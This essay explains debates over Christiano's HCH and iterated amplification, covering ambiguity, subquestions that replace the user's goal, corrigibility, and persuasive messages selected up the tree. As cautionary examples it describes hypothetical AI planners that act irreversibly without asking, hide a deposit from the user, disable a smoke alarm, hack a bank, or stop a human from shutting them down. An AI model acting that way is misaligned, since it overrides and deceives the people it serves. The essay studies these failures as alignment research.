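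*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes a game, which Christiano had played for three rounds, in which two debaters try to convince a judge about the contents of an image. One debater says that the image shows a cat because it has pointed ears. When challenged, she says that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background, and the argument continues down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily, and that a tree could therefore classify images by working upwards from the pixels. This might work even though people don't recognize cats that way.

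Something similar is true of mathematical insight. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* retells a story about the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan and a puzzle. The houses on a street are numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500, and the numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan immediately gave a formula that covered every such street. Asked how, he said he knew the minute he heard the problem. A slower person can work out that the house number x must satisfy x² = n(n + 1)/2, try values of n, and find house 204 on a street of 288. Copies who each did one small step could do this too, and anyone could check their answer by adding up the house numbers.

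In both cases a tree can replace a skill that its owner can't explain, because the result can be checked against something outside her head. The meaning of a sentence can't always be checked this way. If two copies disagree about whether "best" means best for the mother or best medically, they can't settle it by analyzing the question word by word. They need to know about the woman and why she is asking.

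Wei Dai also doubted that a tree could correct its own mistakes about language. If the original person has never learned about implicature, which is what a speaker conveys without stating it, no copy has either. Saunders suggested tracing a bad translation back to the node responsible, much as a programmer traces a bug. Wei Dai answered that a programmer debugging translation software checks at each step whether the result sounds right to her, and that nodes who see only fragments can't do this. Christiano didn't expect to repair trees that way. He would add each failure to a store of past experience and trust the process that makes decisions from that store. He wanted the tree to make fewer errors in the first place than the ordinary learning system it competes with.

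It was also unclear whether a machine could learn the intermediate steps. In 2018 machines could translate but, as far as Wei Dai knew, couldn't apply linguistics to produce a translation. Christiano agreed that this was a general restriction on his scheme, which fails if learning all the subtasks is much harder than learning the task itself. Language models can now both translate and discuss grammar, so this objection is weaker.

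Wei Dai doubted that anyone could train people working on small inputs to detect ambiguities reliably, unless the training amounted to giving them an algorithm to follow. Christiano agreed that reliable detection is "out of reach for a small core of reasoning", meaning the limited set of simple responses from which everything else in the tree is built. He hoped for a core that would never start working against the user as it was amplified, and that would get better at modelling the user and detecting ambiguity. He didn't expect it to be good at either at the start, or after a few rounds of amplification, and he thought it would probably need to query the world.

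If he is right, a node who receives a question can't tell by herself whether it is ambiguous, but the subtree below her might be able to. To find out, she would have to send it a question about the question, which another copy would then have to interpret. Copies at the bottom of the tree have to interpret their questions without any help.

### Human transistors

Saunders thought the comparison with one person working for fifteen minutes was unfair. He suggested that a better test was whether a community of AI researchers with plenty of time could train someone so that she and her assistants would find the ambiguity. Wei Dai replied that this seemed as hard as writing a program that models people and detects errors in its own model. If the nodes can't use their natural understanding, they are "human transistors" carrying out mechanical steps that the researchers might as well run on a computer.

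Christiano gave two answers, and the one he thought more important concerns speed. Researchers might find an algorithm that works but is too slow to use, and iterated amplification could train a fast model to approximate it. Wei Dai pointed out that this needs no human, and that some other method of approximation might do as well. Christiano agreed that the algorithm could take the human's place. He thought that if amplification works, there is about a 50 per cent chance that it works in this form. He knew of no other method of approximation that could compete with the best machine learning.

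His other answer was that people who see only small inputs can still do much more than any program written by hand. Saunders gave the example of a person suggesting possible meanings for a word, so that other copies can consider the sentence under each one. Preparing a person to do this takes far less work than writing a dictionary. When Wei Dai said that dictionaries already exist and aren't very expensive, Christiano replied that people can do the same for grammatical phrases of up to ten words.

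A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words, and even if only a tiny fraction are grammatical, there are too many to list in a dictionary. So people would contribute something here that no table could. But even at a low estimate of five bits a word, ten words of ordinary English allow about 10¹⁵ possibilities, far more than the 10⁸ that Christiano felt safe with.

If the set of possible inputs is small enough to feel safe, Saunders's lookup table could replace the people. They still aren't quite like transistors, because an engineer can specify what a transistor should do, but nobody can specify in advance what a person will say when asked whether "sit still" is an idiom. The table records a person's judgments about small pieces of a sentence but omits the judgment she would have made about the whole.

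### What an exact copy already knows

Philosophers of language use the term "common ground" for much of what a reader needs besides the words. In Robert Stalnaker's account, something is common ground if everyone in a conversation accepts it, believes that the others accept it, believes that the others believe this, and so on. These beliefs about other people matter in practice, because if the woman's husband also knows what her mother means by "fine", but the woman doesn't know that he does, she will still have to explain the letter to him.

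Exact copies start with more common ground than any married couple, because they share the woman's memories and each knows that the others do too. Copies should also be good at the inference Paul Grice described, in which a listener works out what a speaker meant partly from what she could have said but didn't. A node who reads "Which of these three homes is best?" can reason that if she had wanted the highest medical rating, she would probably have asked for that. So if she sees the whole question, she has little excuse for choosing Northgate.

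But common ground grows as a conversation goes on, and a node has missed the conversation above her. Something similar happens when a person finds an old note of her own that reads "ask about Thursday". She left out the subject because she was writing to herself and it was obvious to her at the time. A parent writing to her own copy will be tempted to do the same, and may explain less than she would to a stranger.

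The copy also has to see enough of the question to recall what she knows about it. She can use nearly all of her knowledge if she sees whole sentences. If she sees only a few words and some labels, she still takes "fine" at face value, even though she remembers her mother perfectly. Wei Dai had pictured each node as something like an uploaded person with a day to think before her memory was reset, until Christiano proposed restricting what nodes see. By 2018 he had concluded that the early agents in the restricted scheme would think in very alien ways, without ordinary common sense or a grasp of natural language. He wished Christiano had published a warning to "Throw out all your old intuitions!"

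People can misunderstand each other even when they write in whole sentences and share a good deal of common ground, as the discussion itself showed. Wei Dai wrote his entire post before finding out that Christiano meant something else by "corrigible". Later in the thread, he and Saunders turned out to have misread an example in Christiano's post, and Wei Dai guessed that more than 80 per cent of its readers had been confused as well. Christiano explained what he had meant, then said that his explanation had probably been misunderstood too. All three were experts on the scheme and had the full text in front of them. They discovered the misreadings because they could write back, in a thread of 115 comments.

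### Wei Dai's later view

In November 2025 Wei Dai published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of problems in AI risk that he had tried to make clear to himself and others. The entry on iterated amplification links to his 2018 argument without adding to it. When a reader asked whether anyone had made progress on the listed problems, Dai replied in the comments that Christiano had acknowledged some of the problems he had raised with amplification and had come up with attempted solutions, "which I'm not convinced really work". He didn't say which solutions he meant, or whether they dealt with ambiguity.

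By then he was less concerned with solving such problems quickly. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, another post from that month, he argued that making obscure problems understandable matters more than working on them directly. He feared that company leaders, officials and voters would allow very powerful AI to be developed or deployed without knowing that some of these problems exist.

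## How a subquestion replaces the root's goal

A node can understand her subquestion and still do harm, because her parent may have asked for the wrong thing. The copy who looked for the highest medical rating read her question as her parent meant it, but her parent had left out what the rating was for. This kind of goal substitution matters most when the subquestion leaves out the user, whom the whole tree is supposed to serve.

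Christiano described how a group of cooperative copies could replace the root's goal by accident. One copy has to decide, "What should I do for the user?" She asks a second copy, "What does the user want?", and gets back a description of the user's values. She then asks a third, "What behavior is best according to those values?" A conscientious assistant might ask both questions, but the third copy has no reason to check her plan with the user or to change it if the user objects.

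### A planner with no reason to ask

Suppose the woman tires of comparing care homes and lets an assistant built on HCH act for her. One copy, the interpreter, has to say what she wants, and looks through the questions she has asked so far. Most were about ratings and nurses, so the interpreter makes a reasonable guess and writes, "She wants her mother to have the best possible medical care." Another copy, the planner, has to say which behavior is best, and works from that sentence. Northgate has one room left, and the planner recommends paying its nonrefundable deposit this afternoon.

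The planner has answered her question correctly. If medical care is all that counts, phoning the woman first can only cause delay and might lose the room. If the woman phones to say she has been thinking about her mother's garden, her call is an obstacle by the planner's standard, because acting on it would put the mother in a lower-rated home. No copy wanted to take the decision away from the woman. The interpreter knew she was guessing, but the planner's question includes the guess as a settled fact.

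Saunders uses the same example in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. He says this way of splitting the question isn't corrigible because it produces an action optimized for an approximate model of the user's values. He wants every split to be both corrigible and capable, and says people will need a more precise definition of "corrigible" to tell whether a given split qualifies.

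The planner can see that the deposit is nonrefundable, and Christiano hoped such knowledge would be enough to make a node check first. But she has to rank actions by the medical care they bring, and losing a deposit doesn't affect that ranking.

A real person answering the subquestion might ask, "Are we sure about this?" She probably would if she could read the whole exchange, but she would be less likely to if she saw only "What behavior is best according to [values]?" and a label. Christiano didn't want to rely on her asking. He wrote that a person in this role needs more than good sense, because she must understand which kinds of optimization make a system resist correction. He allowed that a sufficiently paranoid person might already manage this, but he expected it to go well mainly because he expected progress on the theory.

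Even an accurate description of the user's values wouldn't make the planner corrigible. In the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano imagines an AI that has an indirect but correct definition of his long-term values and pursues those values effectively. It would probably take power away from him in the short term to expand faster and keep him safer. He would call this AI aligned but not corrigible.

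He also admitted that he had been sloppy in presenting the example, because the same two steps are fine for a different purpose. A node can predict which action the user would most likely judge best by working out the user's values and then seeing which action fits them best. The result is a prediction about the user, and someone still has to decide what to do with it. The two steps become a problem when a node uses them to choose her own action.

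### What the new wording restores

Christiano's fix is to change the second question so that the planner reads, "Given that my best guess about the user's values are {V}, what should I ..." The braces mark a pointer to the description of the values, so the description can be as long as before.

He calls this "a totally different question" because of the value of information, which is what someone gains by learning more before acting. The best policy according to V does not account for that value. A planner who knows that V is a guess has to consider how likely V is to be wrong, how bad a mistake would be, and whether she could learn more before acting.

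Christiano thinks the planner has to know both that V is uncertain and that it is supposed to be the user's own values, because the second fact determines which information is worth having. A planner who knew only that V was uncertain might spend a week reading about how inspectors rate homes, without realizing that she could learn more by phoning the user.

The new question is also about what "I" should do, which lets the planner consider things that aren't in V. Christiano expects her to plan backwards from V, from the result to the steps that would bring it about. Along the way she may reason that she should "make sure this meddlesome human doesn't have the ability to stop me". She should notice that this step is bad and drop it, regardless of V.

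*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an essay about making AI systems uncertain of their goals, illustrates why an AI that is guessing at its goal can be corrected. A designer writes down an AI's goal and seals it in an envelope. The AI must pursue that goal but can't read it. It decides that the goal is probably to make paperclips, and makes some. When the designer tells it that this is wrong, it stops. If he says that the goal is to make staples, it makes staples. An AI whose goal simply was to make paperclips would have a reason to resist, because switching to staples would mean fewer paperclips.

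### The deposit in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how much the wording can matter. V1 is the interpreter's guess, that the woman puts medical care first, and it is 80 per cent likely. V2 is the other possibility, that she puts her mother's contentment first. Act A is paying Northgate's deposit today. Act B is hiring a visiting nurse and leaving the mother at home for now, which is tolerable under both V1 and V2. The planner can also phone the woman, which lowers the payoff by 1, and then choose the better act.

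| Choice | Worth if V1 is right | Worth if V2 is right | Expected worth to the woman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: pay the deposit | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| B: hire a visiting nurse | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask first, then choose | 9 | 3 | 7.8 |

A planner who has only V1 sees only the column for V1. Paying the deposit scores 10 there and asking first scores 9, so the planner pays. On average, paying is worth 4 to the woman, because one time in five the guess is wrong and paying scores −20. A planner who knows that V1 is a guess phones first to ask, then chooses A if the guess was right and B if it was wrong. That is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 − 1 = 7.8.

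Using the same figures, suppose the planner expects the woman to correct the plan by insisting on B if she hears about the deposit. By V1 alone, B is worth 6 less than A, so hiding the deposit from the woman is worth up to 6. If the planner knows that V1 is a guess, she can infer from the woman's objection that V2 is right, which makes B better than A by 24.

Christiano's warning about bare uncertainty also applies here. A planner might have both sets of values and their probabilities but not know that they describe a woman with a telephone. A and B are then both worth 4 to the planner, so she may as well toss a coin. She is as uncertain as the planner who phones, but her uncertainty doesn't help her because she doesn't know whom to ask.

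Asking isn't always the best choice. If p is the probability that V1 is right, A is worth 30p − 20 and asking first is worth 6p + 3. Asking beats both acts when p is between 1/6 and 23/24 (roughly 17 and 96 per cent). A planner who is 97 per cent sure of V1 will pay the deposit without phoning, which is the right choice if that figure is accurate. But if the interpreter wrote "97 per cent" when her evidence supported only 80 per cent, the woman is no better off than under the old wording.

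The envelope has this limit too. "Fully updated deference", in the essay's title, refers to the worry that an AI will stop deferring to people once it has learned everything it thinks they can teach it. The value of information then gives it no reason to listen, even if its conclusion is wrong. That may be why Christiano's planner also has to refuse certain steps outright, such as making sure nobody can stop her.

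### Toast

Fixing the planner's question doesn't fix the questions she asks next. Christiano says a node should never ask, for example, "What is the fastest way to make the user some toast?" The user does want toast and would like it soon, but speed is the question's only criterion. The fastest method might be to turn the toaster to its highest setting and switch off the smoke alarm so that it doesn't interrupt.

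He offers two replacements. One is "What is the fastest way to corrigibly make the user some toast?" The other is a request for the fastest way and its possible pros and cons, which the human at the node has to work out while devising the method.

The timing matters because a search for the fastest method favors any step that saves time, including dangerous ones that nobody has thought to rule out. A node who reviews the finished plan has to find those steps afterwards, perhaps from a one-line summary such as "toast in forty seconds". The node who devised the plan knew that it involved switching off the smoke alarm, and could have rejected that step while planning.

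Wei Dai had asked why the repaired scheme wouldn't reduce to ordinary value learning, in which an AI infers what a person values and acts on it while allowing for uncertainty. The toast example was part of Christiano's answer. Someone applying value learning naively could describe the goal carefully at the top and then let each step below pursue its own part as hard as possible. Christiano wants no optimization anywhere in the system to work against correction.

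He made the same point about indirect normativity, an earlier proposal of his for defining an AI's goal indirectly. He believes that the right version of that goal would, in the abstract, favor corrigible behavior. But this doesn't establish how an AI will behave while it is still working out what the goal implies. That reasoning has to be corrigible too, and in HCH it happens through subquestions.

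Christiano acknowledged that a reasonable person might add the pros and cons without being told, and said his point was only that there are ways to go wrong. Because a well-meaning node can cause this failure, he thinks people need to work out what the human must do, beyond meaning well, for the system to be aligned.

### Hacking the bank

Saunders and Christiano disagreed about how to classify such failures. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Saunders distinguishes intent corrigibility, which means that a system never optimizes for bad outcomes, from consequence corrigibility, which means that it is competent enough for its actions to leave the user in control. A system could have intent corrigibility but lack consequence corrigibility because it is incompetent.

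He thinks iterated amplification needs a worst-case guarantee for intent, one that holds whatever input the system receives. For consequences, he thinks such a guarantee is impossible for any reasoner with limited powers, and that amplification is only claimed to perform well on average, as part of being generally competent. Giving nodes more information should help with consequences but may endanger intent, while restricting their information does the reverse.

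Wei Dai tested the distinction by asking which kind of failure it would be if he told his AI to make some money for him and it hacked into his bank undetectably, not knowing that this is against his morals.

Christiano considered this a failure of competence, not of corrigibility. He thought such failures can't be avoided in general, although a competent agent would probably avoid one this easy. He also thought this one was far too mild to stop the user from steering the system back towards good outcomes. The AI would have been incorrigible if it had hidden the theft because it knew its user would otherwise correct it, or if it had cut back the usual ways of keeping people informed. An AI has to do these things actively, so he thought they were much easier to rule out than every possible mistake about what a user minds.

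Saunders classified the theft under intent corrigibility. In his view, the AI had formed an approximate model of the user's morals and optimized it "too hard", which led to an action that scored well under the model but badly under the user's actual morals. The AI also failed to ask about its model. It could instead have imitated what a person would do, or used quantilization, which means picking at random from the better part of a range of ordinary actions rather than searching for the best one.

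Saunders contrasted this with a case he would classify under consequences. The user doesn't mind the hacking as long as it doesn't land him in jail. The AI understands this and makes a plan that it thinks the police won't discover, but it underestimates them, and he goes to jail.

Much of the disagreement arises because Wei Dai's description of the bank case covers what the AI did and what it didn't know, but not how it arrived at the plan. Saunders assumes it used something very like the original two-step split, which Christiano also considers incorrigible. Christiano seems to picture an assistant who is trying to help, sees an opportunity and has no idea that anyone would object. If the AI had reached the plan by asking which behavior was best according to a list of the user's values, Christiano would presumably object to that question, even if he still blamed the theft on ignorance.

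Whether the theft is a failure of intent or of competence determines what amplification has to guarantee. Amplification has to rule out a failure of intent for every possible input, but it only needs to make a failure of competence rare and recoverable. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* states the weaker position when it says that Christiano doesn't claim his approach will produce an agent that never acts on a misunderstanding of its user's commands or values.

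Saunders's classification sounds more demanding, but it gives some reason for hope. He says that to avoid the theft, an AI needs to know that optimizing an approximate goal can have unwanted results, but it needn't understand its user very well. A planner who knows nothing about the mother could learn this.

Another commenter in the thread made a similar distinction. Suppose an AI scores each action by adding up several features that people can understand, and it decides to punch someone. It might do so because its weights on many features are each a little wrong, or because it gives a high score to a single feature, "this action prevents the human from turning me off". The commenter wanted to prevent the second cause and thought this more achievable than preventing the first. The person who had raised the problem doubted this, because a tree in the early stages of training, with no context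 at any node, might not recognize a deceptive action that any human would see through.

Wei Dai asked Christiano how wrong an AI can be about its user's values before it stops counting as trying to do what the user wants. Christiano had no formal definition, but said he reads the phrase *de dicto*, so that the AI aims at whatever fits the description "what the user wants". Under the repaired question, the planner likewise aims to serve the user's values and is given V as the best current account of them, whereas under the original question she serves V itself.

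Christiano also has to assume that if the AI can devise a plan that scores well because it kills someone, it can probably also notice that the plan involves killing someone, and understand that this is bad or at least worth checking. He thought people could verify some of these assumptions by experiment, but that others would take work even to state clearly. The repaired wording depends on a more modest assumption of the same kind, because a planner who knows that V is a guess will phone about the deposit only if it occurs to her that somebody might mind.

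### Putting the purpose into every subquestion

The obvious remedy is to remind every node of the purpose of her work. Christiano asked whether this could be done at every level of the tree and answered, "I'm not sure, it looks doable to me". He compared this doubt to his basic uncertainty about whether amplification works. He expected that doing everything corrigibly would require a larger tree for the same performance. He hoped the model that learns to imitate the tree would need little extra capacity, because the only additional things it would have to learn are those that corrigibility itself requires.

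He didn't say how much larger the tree would be. As a rough illustration, the tree of ten levels with ten subquestions per node uses about 1.1 billion person-days. If the person at each node sends an eleventh subquestion, asking whether her plan could work against the user, and the copies who receive that question do the same, the total rises to about 2.6 billion. This increase matters much less for an imaginary tree than it would for a real office.

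Passing on V could take more work than passing on the reminder itself. Christiano describes V as a giant tree of messages, with entries such as "In situations with character {x} the user mostly cares about {y}". An entry would also include the caveat that this might change if the node could influence certain other things. Each pair of braces can stand for a large subtree, containing the relevant facts and the conditions under which the user would change her mind. A good entry for the woman might be that she mostly cares about medical care when choosing a home, unless the choice affects [what her mother lives for]. A planner who opened the bracketed pointer would learn that the garden matters to her mother.

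The reminder is fairly compatible with the restrictions Christiano wants for security. The phrase "given my best guess about the user's values" is the same for every user, so it reveals little about the parent question, and even a low-bandwidth overseer could have it among her permitted inputs. She would still have to learn, in fragments, what V contains.

Saunders suggested conveying much of the purpose by preparing the people beforehand instead of stating it in the questions. Researchers could train them in AI safety and write an "overseer's manual" with a checklist for behaving corrigibly and a discussion of how requests could be misread once broken into small pieces. They could also try to trick the people into mistakes before letting them start. Saunders thought this preparation should be safe, since it involves people in normal circumstances. He later commented that the training could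 cover just how to avoid incorrigible actions, leaving each person to use her own judgment about the rest.

Such a manual might work well for the toast question. "Never ask for the fastest way to do something without asking what else it would do" is easy to remember and applies to both toast and care homes. But someone has to know what to put in the manual. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano said he didn't know exactly what the overseer should do to be corrigible, so he didn't feel he could write a good sentence explaining it.

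The misunderstandings over Christiano's own example show how hard this is. Saunders thought the split was incorrigible only if the planner had a better model of the user than the interpreter did. Such a planner could foresee that the user would object to pursuing V and that the objection would lower her score, so she would keep quiet. If her model was no better, or if she optimized only mildly, Saunders thought the split might be acceptable. Christiano replied that the planner's question was never going to be robustly corrigible, even with a very good model of the user and very mild optimization. Saunders had found one reason a planner might deceive the user, but even a planner who knows too little to deceive anyone can pay the deposit without asking.

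Wei Dai misread Christiano differently. Leaving out uncertainty about the user's values seemed to him too obvious a mistake, so he assumed that the description of those values would include it and that the planner would take it into account. He looked for a subtler point and decided Christiano meant that a corrigible system should give more priority to keeping the user in control. He said one more sentence, beginning "instead, to be corrigible, it should", would have prevented the confusion.

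Two readers and one short example are weak evidence of how often nodes would go wrong, and Christiano had admitted that the example was carelessly worded. Wei Dai's mistake is mildly encouraging, because he gave the question a sensible meaning it lacked, as a human node might. But two people can make reasonable assumptions and still misunderstand each other. An interpreter may leave out her doubts about V, assuming any planner will know that values are uncertain. If the planner then takes V at face value, assuming the interpreter would have mentioned any doubts, the woman loses her deposit.

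An interpreter who does try to state her doubts has to know how large they are. Christiano expected his system to improvise its account of someone's values at first, and Wei Dai asked how such a system would know the limits of that account without a theory of how to learn values. Christiano agreed that recognizing one's own errors may be a hard problem. But he saw no reason to predict a simple, systematic error such as overconfidence, and he thought the system could admit ignorance or hand the question to some other process. Wei Dai pointed out that the system would first have to realize that it should do one of these things.

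## What happens to answers on the way back up

Even if the woman words her question perfectly and every copy understands it, the answers lose detail as they go back up the tree. A copy reads pages of material and replies in a few lines. Her parent in the tree reads several such replies and sends up a few lines of her own. In a tree of ten levels this happens nine times, so the woman sees almost none of the evidence behind her answer.

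### Two falls at Orchard House

Suppose the woman has remembered to mention the garden, and one of her subquestions is which home is safest. The copy who gets it asks a second copy to compare how often residents fall. The second copy asks a third to read Orchard House's accident book and a fourth to read Northgate's.

The first helper replies, "Two falls last year, both before they put in handrails." The second replies, "No falls last year." Northgate counts a fall only if the resident needed a doctor. The second helper saw this in a footnote but left it out because every home must have some rule about what counts, and nothing in her question suggested that this one mattered. It matters because Orchard House records every stumble, but only the first helper knows that, and she left it out for the same reason.

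The copy comparing the homes reports that Northgate had no falls and Orchard House had two. She has to cover three homes in a few lines, so she leaves out the handrails. The copy one level up shortens this to "Northgate is the safest", and the woman gives up the garden for a home where people may well fall more often.

A caveat can get lost even when every copy is careful, because whether it is worth passing on can depend on what another copy found. The helper who knows the caveat hasn't seen the other answer and may leave it out, so the parent can receive both answers without knowing the caveat exists.

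A parent can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose two copies, one looking at staffing and the other at hygiene, each report that they are 80 per cent sure Northgate is well run. If they used independent evidence and their parent started with no view either way, she should now be about 94 per cent sure. If both relied on the same visit by one inspector, she should be only 80 per cent sure, but she can't tell this from their replies, which don't mention the inspector.

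The replies could include pointers to the accident books and the inspector's report. But the parent delegated the reading because she had no time for it, and a short, confident answer gives her no reason to open them.

An engineer in a 2022 forum discussion of HCH thought that losses like these would ruin most real design work. The engineer wrote that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only if they constantly explain things to each other, until they all understand much of the same job. If 100 people each spent a tenth of the time on it, the project would collapse. Sometimes the best way to solve a problem with the laser is to change the algorithm, but only someone who knows about both will notice. A node asked about lasers will report that no suitable laser exists, and her parent will probably conclude that the device can't be built.

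### Messages that people like to pass on

In these examples the tree only loses information. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in the same discussion that the tree also selects for messages that are likely to be repeated, and that a large enough tree will deliver the most repeatable ones to the root. He argued this in comments under his own post attacking HCH, a post he described as an uncharitable rant and not his considered opinion.

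His example starts with a node far down the tree who ignores her task and instead replies that the person at the top "urgently needs to know X!", giving an argument for X. If her parent finds this convincing, the parent passes it up, and the next node may do the same. Other copies also send up urgent messages, and a node who receives two of them has to choose which to pass on. She will tend to choose the one she finds more compelling. If even a small share of the nodes in an exponentially large tree write such messages, the one that reaches the root may have been chosen over an enormous number of others. X being true improves the message's chances only insofar as it makes the message more convincing.

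The first node may sincerely believe that X is urgent, and the nodes above her may sincerely think they are helping. Similarly, a shop that keeps whichever salesmen sell the most will end up with very confident salesmen, even though none of them decided to be confident to make money.

Wentworth added that two habits of decent people make this worse. They tend to leave out evidence against their own answers and to blame another part of the work when something goes wrong. Copies of a decent person would do the same. An answer is more convincing without its counterevidence, so it gets passed further up the tree.

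A commenter in another discussion expected the winning messages to resemble ordinary human nature, "just turned up to 11". Nodes retell what they hear in their own words, so a message that depends on its exact form, like a hypnotic pattern of flashing lights, would soon break down. A message can last only if someone who hears a slightly garbled version restores it when she passes it on. In the woman's case, a message like "She'll feel abandoned wherever you put her" would survive almost any paraphrase, because every copy already feels guilty about her mother.

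Keeping the replies short may not help much. Another participant in that discussion pointed out that a short message only has to get the parent to ask the next question, not do all the persuading itself. The eight-word reply "Before choosing, find out what your brother wants" could lead the parent to devote a whole subtree to the brother.

### A model with invented numbers

A simple model, with invented numbers, illustrates how many off-task but persuasive messages reach the root, depending on the chance that nodes pass them on. Each node has b children, so there are bᵈ nodes at depth d. A share p of these nodes send such a message, and each message has a chance s of being passed up each level. A message must go up d levels to reach the root, so the expected number that arrive is p × bᵈ × sᵈ, or p(bs)ᵈ.

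Let p be 0.0001 and b be 5. At depth 10 there are about 9.8 million nodes, and about 980 of them send such a message. The table gives the expected number of these messages that reach the root from three depths.

| Chance s of getting up each level | From depth 5 | From depth 10 | From depth 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.3 | 0.0008 | 0.006 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.024 | 5.9 | 350,000 |

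When s is 0.2, each node's five children exactly offset the messages lost at each level. A deeper tree is safer if s is below 0.2 and more dangerous if s is above it. Doubling s from 0.3 to 0.6 makes the expected number of messages that reach the top from depth 10 about a thousand times larger.

The selection that worries Wentworth also occurs in the model. Suppose that 1 per cent of the off-task messages at depth 10 are catchy, with an s of 0.6, and the rest are ordinary, with an s of 0.3. The expected numbers reaching the root are then 0.059 catchy messages and 0.0057 ordinary ones. The catchy share therefore rises from 1 per cent at depth 10 to about 91 per cent at the root.

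In the model, each node decides independently whether to pass a message on. Copies of one person won't be that independent, since they tend to fall for the same arguments. In the extreme case, 30 per cent of the messages convince every copy and the rest convince none. A message still has a 0.3 chance of getting up the first level, but about 290 messages from depth 10 reach the root instead of 0.006. Real copies would fall somewhere between these two cases, since each reads the message in different words and alongside different replies.

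A few lines can't fit 290 urgent messages, or even five. The model leaves out this limit, which would reduce the number of messages that arrive but increase the competition among them. It also leaves out any attempt by the nodes to check the messages they receive.

It also counts every off-task message as harmful, though the root needs some of them. If a copy who is looking up the parking at Orchard House discovers that the home will build over its garden in the spring, she should report that instead. A rule that nodes must ignore anything off-task would protect the woman from nonsense that spreads between copies, but it would also keep this news from her.

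Nobody has measured p or s for a real person, and reasonable guesses could put s on either side of the danger line. Wentworth thought that a society of his own copies might cope, because they would watch for this kind of selection. He wasn't confident of that, and he was much more pessimistic about most other people. He wrote that most people probably believe copies of themselves would avoid the failings of ordinary bureaucracies, and that most of them are probably wrong.

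### Whether shared values would fix a bureaucracy

Wentworth calls HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and expects it to fail much as real bureaucracies do. Defenders usually argue that real bureaucrats have careers and departments to protect, whereas the nodes only want to help. Wentworth replied that most real bureaucrats are also decent people who honestly try to help, and their organizations still work badly.

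Wei Dai thought this carried over intuitions from human institutions without an argument. He had studied the economics of how firms and industries organize themselves. Its theories explain waste by assuming that people have different interests, and he thought most of the inefficiencies in the models would disappear without this assumption. It would then be hard to explain why large hierarchical firms exist, since everyone could sell their work as independent contractors. Copies of one person come close to having no conflicting interests, so the theories give little reason to expect the same failures in HCH.

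Wentworth drew a different lesson from the same literature. He thinks a major limit on organizations is credit assignment, or working out whose contribution made a result better or worse. People who share a goal still need this information, even though they don't need the incentives that economists usually focus on. A well-intentioned factory manager, for example, needs prices as much as a selfish one does to know what the factory's steel would be worth elsewhere.

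The mistake about the falls is an example of this. If the woman's mother later breaks a hip at Northgate, the woman will want to know which part of the tree to distrust. Both helpers gave true answers and would willingly admit a fault, but neither knows that her answer did any harm.

Wei Dai pointed out that everybody in human institutions has a reason to claim too much credit, and asked how Wentworth could know from those institutions what would happen if people had no such reason. Wentworth cited startups of about twenty people where he had worked. Nearly everyone there seemed to want the same thing and hardly anyone tried to game the credit, but the startups still had "no shortage" of coordination problems.

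A third participant, from the team at Lightcone, gave two examples from personal experience. Early in the pandemic, the members of a shared house spent hours every week negotiating rules, such as whether they could order takeaway if they heated it in the oven for twenty minutes. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar per microcovid (a one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid), based on what an infection would cost everyone in the house. Each person could then do anything and pay for the risk, which nearly ended the negotiating. The price let each of them see how much a walk with a friend would cost the others. It didn't fix any cheating, because they had always trusted one another to report honestly.

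At Lightcone, colleagues often named a price when someone asked them to stay late for a meeting or move their desk. The participant sometimes thought a request was obviously right, then heard a much higher price than expected and learned of a drawback nobody had mentioned.

Wei Dai accepted that prices carry information, but added that when interests differ, each side also has a reason to distort the price, so some trades that would help both don't happen. He thought HCH could do the work of finding out what something costs somebody else, because it has "an infinite tree of free labor". He said he was still pretty skeptical of HCH, for this and other reasons, but he wanted Wentworth to explain why shared values and unlimited free labor wouldn't be enough.

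The two examples support Wentworth less than they seem to. The housemates were honest, but one might badly want to see a friend while another was afraid of falling ill, so they didn't share a goal the way copies of one woman do. The falls support him better, because there the copies shared a goal and still lacked each other's information. Free labor could solve that particular problem, since a thousand copies could compare how homes count falls, but someone would first have to suspect that the counts differ. Their findings would then have to go up the tree in a few lines, like everything else. In the model, each extra node is also one more place where a catchy message can start.

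Wentworth's own reply about labor was that if adding coordinators kept helping, he would expect most institutions to spend the largest part of their budgets on them, and they don't. He then countered that managers may avoid hiring coordinators because the coordinators would compete with them for influence, a problem copies of one person wouldn't have.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave a reason for hope that Wentworth partly accepted. In a human organization, the cost of teaching everyone elaborate rules for working together rises with the number of people. A system that uses one model for every node has to learn the rules only once, so its nodes could follow much more sophisticated ones for the same money. Wentworth said that if this was what would make HCH work, people should already be testing it on humans. Shah also noted that after 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions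 per node, the tree would approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which could use strategies that no human organization can. Wentworth thought that bureaucracies get worse as they grow, and saw no reason for this to reverse at enormous sizes. Shah agreed that selection among messages could become a major problem, but he didn't think real organizations provide good evidence that it would make a team worse than no team.

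### An aligned tree from aligned copies

Christiano saw no automatic reason for a tree to be aligned just because its nodes are. In his 2018 discussion with Wei Dai he wrote, "A giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned." Wei Dai asked whether the same could happen to one person working alone. Christiano said it could, because a long computation that he carries out himself may be unaligned even if he isn't. If a kind woman follows a program line by line without understanding it, her kindness doesn't ensure that the program does good.

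He hoped to show by induction that alignment is preserved. The smallest tree is one person working alone, the next adds helpers who work alone, and each larger tree adds a level at the top. The induction requires a property that the person has when working alone and that is enough to make any system aligned. It also requires a proof that if the helpers have this property, a person who combines their answers has it too. The result would then hold for a tree of any depth.

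The third requirement is the hard one, and good intentions are not enough to meet it. A well-meaning person who reads replies from well-meaning helpers may send up a message that reached her only because it persuades people like her. Wei Dai understood Christiano to hope that alignment, combined with some further, still unknown property, would carry over. Christiano replied that one could either strengthen the property in this way or change how the copies work together.

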